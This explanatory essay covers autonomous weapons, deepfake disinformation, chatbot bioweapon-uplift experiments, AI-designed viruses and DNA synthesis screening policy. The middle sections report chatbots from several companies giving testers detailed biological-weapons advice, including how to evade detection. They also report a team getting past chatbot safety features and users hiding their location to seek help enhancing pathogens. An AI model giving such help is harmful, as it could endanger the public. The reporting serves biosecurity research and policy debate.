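It is harder to judge how well such drones would choose targets. Jette's example, telling a Volkswagen from an infantry fighting vehicle, is fairly easy because the two look different. Telling a soldier from a civilian is harder, particularly away from a clear front line. Mako's account doesn't show how the drones made that distinction or whether they made mistakes.

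Mako wrote that the test, if confirmed, would be the first publicly reported use of fully autonomous weapons against people in combat. That is doubtful, because a 2021 United Nations report suggested that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had autonomously hunted retreating troops in Libya. Open-source analysts later thought that in Ukraine, Russia had used a loitering munition (a drone that circles until it finds something to attack) with AI that could pick a target. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists covered both cases, under the headlines "Was a flying killer robot used in Libya? Quite possibly" and "Russia may have used a killer robot in Ukraine. Now what?" The Bulletin's search listing has no bylines, so neither article can be attributed to Field.

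Another Bulletin article on the Libyan case warned that verifying the use of such a weapon would be extremely difficult. Mako gives part of the reason. A drone with no data link may leave no operator logs or video, and without them an investigator may be unable to tell whether a person or a program chose the target. Outsiders therefore depend largely on what armies and manufacturers choose to disclose.

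This is also a problem for regulation. When Field wrote in 2019, countries had been debating autonomous weapons at the United Nations for years, and Conn had testified there in favor of a ban. By August 2026 the talks had still produced no binding rules. Small Wars Journal reported that the United States, China and Russia tended to resist such rules to keep their flexibility and military edge. Mako opposed a total ban because adversaries might ignore it. He wanted international standards for testing and accountability, with human judgment in every lethal decision. His proposal is more likely than Conn's to win American support, but states could violate either in secret.

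### Deepfakes and the Bulletin's 2026 disinformation issue

Field's part in the Bulletin's coverage of deepfakes is difficult to establish. The magazine's article lists show his byline without headlines, once under Technology and Security and once, with Thomas Gaulkin, under Special Topics. Another listed byline probably belongs to a roundup of the magazine's best disruptive technology stories of 2021, which included articles on drone swarms and opponents of vaccines. These listings are not enough to attribute to him any particular claim about faked video, elections or what platforms should do.

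The Bulletin's view of the subject in those years is clearer from an article by other writers. In *Meme Warfare*, Yankoski, Scheirer and Weninger (2021) argued that deepfakes had not influenced the 2020 US presidential election, despite alarming predictions, and had not yet shaped any major world event. Cruder fakes could have more influence. One popular video appeared to show Joe Biden wearing a wire during a debate, but the "wire" was a crease in his shirt. The three writers wanted AI countermeasures to focus on popular fakes, however badly made.

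The technology has improved a great deal since then. CSIS's *Crossing the Deepfake Rubicon* described an experiment in which people could no longer reliably tell real images, audio and video from those made with publicly available AI tools. It also noted that people's ability to recognize such fakes was still the main defense against them. Science Friday's *Deepfakes Are Everywhere. What Can We Do?* (2026) recounted how AI-made images of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro spread online after US forces captured him. The images were probably easier to believe because the capture was real.

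None of this refutes Yankoski and colleagues on influence, because the CSIS experiment measured whether people could spot a fake, not whether a fake changes a vote or a policy. If people cannot spot fakes, though, teaching them to look harder will not help much. Wilde (2025), writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, recommended improving institutional safeguards rather than digital ones.

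The Bulletin devoted much of its March 2026 issue to disinformation. Field did not write the introduction, and the four contributions it describes are by or with other people. Drollette (2026), in *Disinformation as a multiplier of existential threat*, argued that trickery was ancient but that AI had made it quick to produce convincing fakes in very large numbers. In the issue's most alarming essay, Herb Lin, a former member of the Bulletin's Science and Security Board, set out three scenarios in which AI-made material misleads leaders, contaminates intelligence or confuses the signals that nuclear powers send one another.

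*How AI-enabled corruption of the information environment* (2026), a Genetic Literacy Project reprint of passages that appear to come from the same essay, argues that false information about an unlikely event can lead to a decision with enormous consequences. This is believable because analysts in a crisis have little time to check what they receive. But the three scenarios are hypothetical, and they show how escalation could happen, not how likely it is. The false US intelligence report about a Chinese ship in the spring of 2026 is a real case of AI-generated misinformation reaching the military, although nobody appears to have planted it.

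Polina Sinovets wrote about Russia's false claim in the autumn of 2022 that Ukraine was about to set off a "dirty bomb", a device that spreads radioactive material. She argued that President Vladimir Putin was preparing a justification for using a tactical nuclear weapon, and wanted to deter attacks while 20,000 to 30,000 Russian troops withdrew across the Dnipro River from part of Kherson. Drollette wrote that the campaign used deepfakes along with other disinformation. The case is good evidence that disinformation can raise nuclear danger, but weaker evidence about AI, because a false accusation by a nuclear power would have been dangerous even without faked images.

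The issue also covered health misinformation, which is closer to Field's current work on biosecurity. Lisa Fazio wrote that conspiracy theorists now ran the US Department of Health and Human Services and spent their days spreading false health information. Better deepfake detection would do little to stop this. Drollette's introduction suggested working on the supply of misinformation, the demand for it, its distribution and people's readiness to accept it, but acknowledged that social media companies seemed to be giving up on fact-checking.

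## Chatbots, AI-designed viruses and AI policy, 2023 to 2026

Since chatbots came into wide use in late 2022, Matt Field has written mostly about biology, and other writers have handled general coverage of chatbots for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. None of the seven articles on the Bulletin's *large language models* page has his byline. Thomas Gaulkin wrote the one about weapons experts who tried to make OpenAI's GPT-4 do bad things, and Sara Goudarzi wrote one about chatbot hype.

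In 2019 Field wrote about nuclear command systems and tank turrets. In early 2024 he reported on an experiment by RAND, a US research organization, that tested whether chatbots help people plan a biological attack. He later interviewed Michael Osterholm about pandemics from any cause. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Osterholm thought the failure to examine the COVID-19 response in depth was a big problem. In September 2026 Field edited Guerra's article on AI-designed viruses.

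### Two experiments with chatbots

RAND (2024) tested whether a chatbot could supply knowledge that an attacker lacked. Walsh (2024) explained the design in a Bulletin article that March. RAND recruited 15 teams of three people to play the attackers, and each team planned one of four kinds of biological attack. Every team could use the internet. For each kind of attack, one team also had a chatbot and another had a different chatbot. Outside evaluators then scored the written plans.

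The evaluators judged none of the plans likely to succeed, and RAND found no statistically significant difference between teams with chatbots and teams without. DailyAI reported that the chatbot teams' plans were, if anything, slightly less workable. RAND announced that large language models did not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state group. Walsh thought this might be an overstatement, because the experiment had tested only planning. The study also had only two chatbot teams for each kind of attack, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

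Partway through the study, RAND noticed that some teams were struggling to get past the chatbots' safety features, so it added a team with a lot of experience of language models. That team's average score was almost double that of the corresponding teams. RAND took this as a sign that the people on a team mattered more than access to a chatbot. But the experienced team was also good at reading the academic literature, and it's impossible to tell from one team which skill made the difference. The score would also fit the possibility that chatbots mainly help people who know how to use them, which would make the study's conclusion less reassuring.

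OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 helped individuals find the key information for one defined scenario, and concluded that it gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy. Critics objected to a correction that made it harder for a result to count as statistically significant. Researchers often make such corrections when they test many comparisons at once, but without this one the chatbot's benefit would have been significant. The scoring was also flawed, because a participant who missed an early step got no credit for later correct steps and could score about as badly as someone who had found nothing.

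Walsh regarded both experiments as starting points for better research. Walsh also pointed out that a company paying for studies of its own product has an apparent conflict of interest, while a nonprofit may not get access to unreleased models. Even if both results were right in 2024, they are weak evidence about the far more capable chatbots of 2026. Christopher Mouton, one of the RAND researchers, warned at the time that future models might close the knowledge gap.

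### Knowledge and laboratory skill

The experts disagree about what has kept biological attacks rare. A chatbot that explains biology clearly to anyone is dangerous if the main barrier is knowledge, but its explanations help much less if the hard parts are laboratory work, getting materials and organizing people in secret.

Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on pandemic preparedness, argued in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that easier access to knowledge matters. He saw "a pretty stark qualitative difference" between getting everything in one answer to a typed question and hunting for the pieces and probably failing. Seth Donoughe, who co-wrote a study of the subject, was more worried about chatbots helping with troubleshooting. Biologists spend much of their time working out why an experiment has failed, and safety experts had long counted on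 this difficulty to stop terrorists. Time reported in July 2025 that chatbots could now give amateurs accurate advice on such problems.

RAND has also published work on this side of the argument. Its *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* challenges the importance of tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain through practice and find hard to write down. It describes a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb, and it documents accurate instructions from three AI models released in 2024. The bomber's case shows that determined amateurs sometimes succeed, but he made an explosive, not a living organism, and the case doesn't show how many people tried something similar and gave up. The dialogues with the models also don't show whether a beginner could have followed the instructions.

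Abi Olvera, who has been an editorial fellow at the Bulletin, interviewed people who had worked in laboratories for decades. In *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, she reported nine factors that make biological weapons rare and concluded that the weapons are "genuinely difficult to make". She thought near-term AI might change this less than people expect. Her interviewees' first-hand experience is a good reason to listen to them, but they may underestimate a tool that corrects beginners' mistakes as they happen, because nobody trained that way when they were learning.

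Laboratory experiments with beginners could settle some of this. A group called Active Site has run one in which participants assembled a harmless agent. The magazine article *Bio hazards* notes that no public experiment has shown whether AI can help make a disease-causing virus or bacterium. Such an experiment would be hard to justify, so there may never be direct evidence.

The debate may also have focused too much on complete beginners. Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-term Resilience in London is particularly worried about people with some expertise. According to a summary by Wiblin, the biosecurity researcher Richard Moulange similarly argues that the real danger lies with attackers of middling skill. This seems the most plausible way to reconcile the two sides. Someone who can already work in a laboratory but gets stuck has more to gain from a good adviser than a complete beginner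 or a specialist who doesn't need help. The score of RAND's experienced team is consistent with that, though it is only one team.

### What scientists and users asked chatbots

In April 2026 the *New York Times* reported that several widely available chatbots had given biosecurity experts detailed answers about biological weapons. The experts consult for AI companies and test their products for dangerous behavior. The answers dealt with getting genetic material, changing pathogens and releasing them in public, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Bots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). Some included advice on avoiding detection. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, said one chatbot discussed making a pathogen resistant to treatment and pointed out a weakness in a transit system.

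Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, shared conversations with OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. He withheld others because he thought they were too dangerous to share. The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), a reprint of the *Times* report, calls him "something of a Cassandra" in his field.

These accounts are strong evidence that chatbots from several companies had gaps in their safeguards. They are weaker evidence about how much the answers would help an attacker, because the experts knew what to ask and could recognize a useful reply. Unlike RAND, the experts also did not compare the chatbots with an ordinary internet search, and a plan that sounds convincing can still fail in the laboratory.

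In March 2024, Walsh wrote that nobody had reported a case of biological misuse involving AI. In October 2026, Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, cited five cases disclosed by Anthropic in which users hid which country they were in while asking Claude for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. These requests show that people outside the testing community are seeking such help, but their motives are harder to judge, because a legitimate researcher might also hide a location to use a service not offered there. Many scientists still think existing safeguards are enough, according to MIT Technology Review Japan's *AIが生物兵器を生む日*, a September article whose title means roughly "the day AI gives rise to a biological weapon".

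### Viruses designed with AI

A chatbot mostly recombines existing knowledge. Biological design tools are AI systems that analyze and design molecules, for instance by predicting a protein's shape or proposing a new protein. Before 2020, working out the shape of a single protein could take months or years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Because these tools can help experts do things that were previously impossible, the argument about untrained attackers only partly applies to them.

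On August 6, 2026, *Science* published work by Stanford researchers who had used AI to design new viruses, then made them and showed that they could infect and kill the bacterium *E. coli*. The viruses do not infect people. Kovac reported in *AI just created a virus not found in nature* that the tool was Evo 2, which can suggest designs for whole genomes, and that the laboratory results had exceeded expectations. The method might lead to treatments for infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

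The idea predated that summer. In their interview for 80,000 Hours, Moulange and Wiblin had discussed an earlier paper on an AI-made genome for a bacteria-killing virus, and the Bulletin's Science and Security Board had mentioned such work when it set the Doomsday Clock in January.

Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026) reported, however, that AI-enabled biology still takes a huge amount of manual laboratory work. But a former official told Axios that AI gives people with limited experience a better chance of success in their experiments. Both can be true, since the Stanford team had to make and test its designs by hand but had far more good designs to test than it could have thought up without AI.

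### The article Field edited

Guerra responded to the *Science* paper in the Bulletin on September 4. Guerra opens with a common saying in biosecurity, that nature is the world's worst bioterrorist, and argues that it may soon be out of date. Modern bioterrorists have mostly used substances that harm dozens of people at a time and do not spread from person to person, whereas a newly designed virus might spread. Moulange rejects the saying outright, arguing that people can engineer things far worse than anything in nature.

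Guerra wants several layers of defense, because a determined attacker could get past any one of them:

- Companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA should have to check that customers are legitimate, keep records of orders and compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences. The same rules should cover sales of the machines that make DNA.
- Governments should limit access to some of the data that AI models learn from, particularly data on how easily viruses spread and how deadly they are.
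- An early warning system should catch a new outbreak quickly, and forensic methods should trace an engineered virus to its maker.
- Countries should respond to every outbreak fast enough, and publicly enough, to convince attackers that they would achieve little.

Guerra also wants international cooperation, especially with China, because controls that cover half the world would not work.

The proposal is sensible partly because Guerra admits its weaknesses. Some people can grow biological material without buying any DNA, some experts don't need AI, and users can extract restricted information from even well-guarded models. In the warning, which Field edited for the Bulletin, Guerra also gives the main evidence against panic by saying that AI models cannot yet design viruses that infect humans and that the *Science* result required elite scientists and well-equipped laboratories.

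Deterrence and limits on data are both weaker than they look. Many viral genomes are already public, so limits on data would mostly protect what researchers collect from now on. Guerra writes that "the certainty of being caught" discourages an attack, but investigators cannot promise certainty, and someone willing to die may not care. Fast response is easier to defend, since it would save lives in a natural outbreak too. Osterholm's complaint about COVID-19 suggests that the United States cannot yet deter an attack this way.

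### Rules on synthetic DNA

The best evidence for Guerra's first demand comes from a test by Esvelt's team at MIT. In *Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences*, Esvelt (2024) told a US Senate committee that the team had ordered DNA fragments of a past pandemic influenza virus from 38 companies, with the FBI's approval. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported in June 2024 that the researchers had received all the genetic material needed to recreate the virus, as well as a toxin. The team concluded that nearly all the screening in use in October 2023 had failed to reject lightly disguised orders.

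The test exposed a serious gap, but it did not involve a real attacker, and turning DNA into an infectious virus still takes skill. Esvelt told the senators that thousands of people have that skill. The Bulletin article covers Field's usual subject, but the copy republished by the University of Nebraska Medical Center has no byline, so it is unclear whether he wrote it.

Screening was voluntary when the MIT team placed its orders. US health officials had recommended a framework in 2010 and updated it in 2023. According to CSET's *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, most suppliers had committed to screening through an industry consortium. In an executive order on AI that autumn, President Joe Biden told the government to develop a screening framework and ways to stress-test it. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

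The framework came out in 2024 and required buyers with federal funding to use only suppliers who attested that they screened customers and sequences. In May 2025, Trump signed an order to revise or replace it and to encourage "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable" screening, Big Think reported, but the new version was apparently still pending in January 2026. Both presidents attached the requirement to federal money, as Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* notes, so it did not bind buyers who paid privately. The 2024 framework also relied largely on suppliers' own attestations, a weak safeguard given the MIT result.

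The leaders of all the major AI companies endorsed an approach to gene-synthesis screening in June 2026, according to Guerra. Their support may help a bill pass Congress, but it also suits them, because DNA suppliers would bear most of the cost of screening. When Guerra wrote in September, mandatory screening was still proposed legislation in the United States. A few other governments have moved toward formal requirements, but with little enforcement. A buyer turned away by one company can therefore look for a less careful one abroad.
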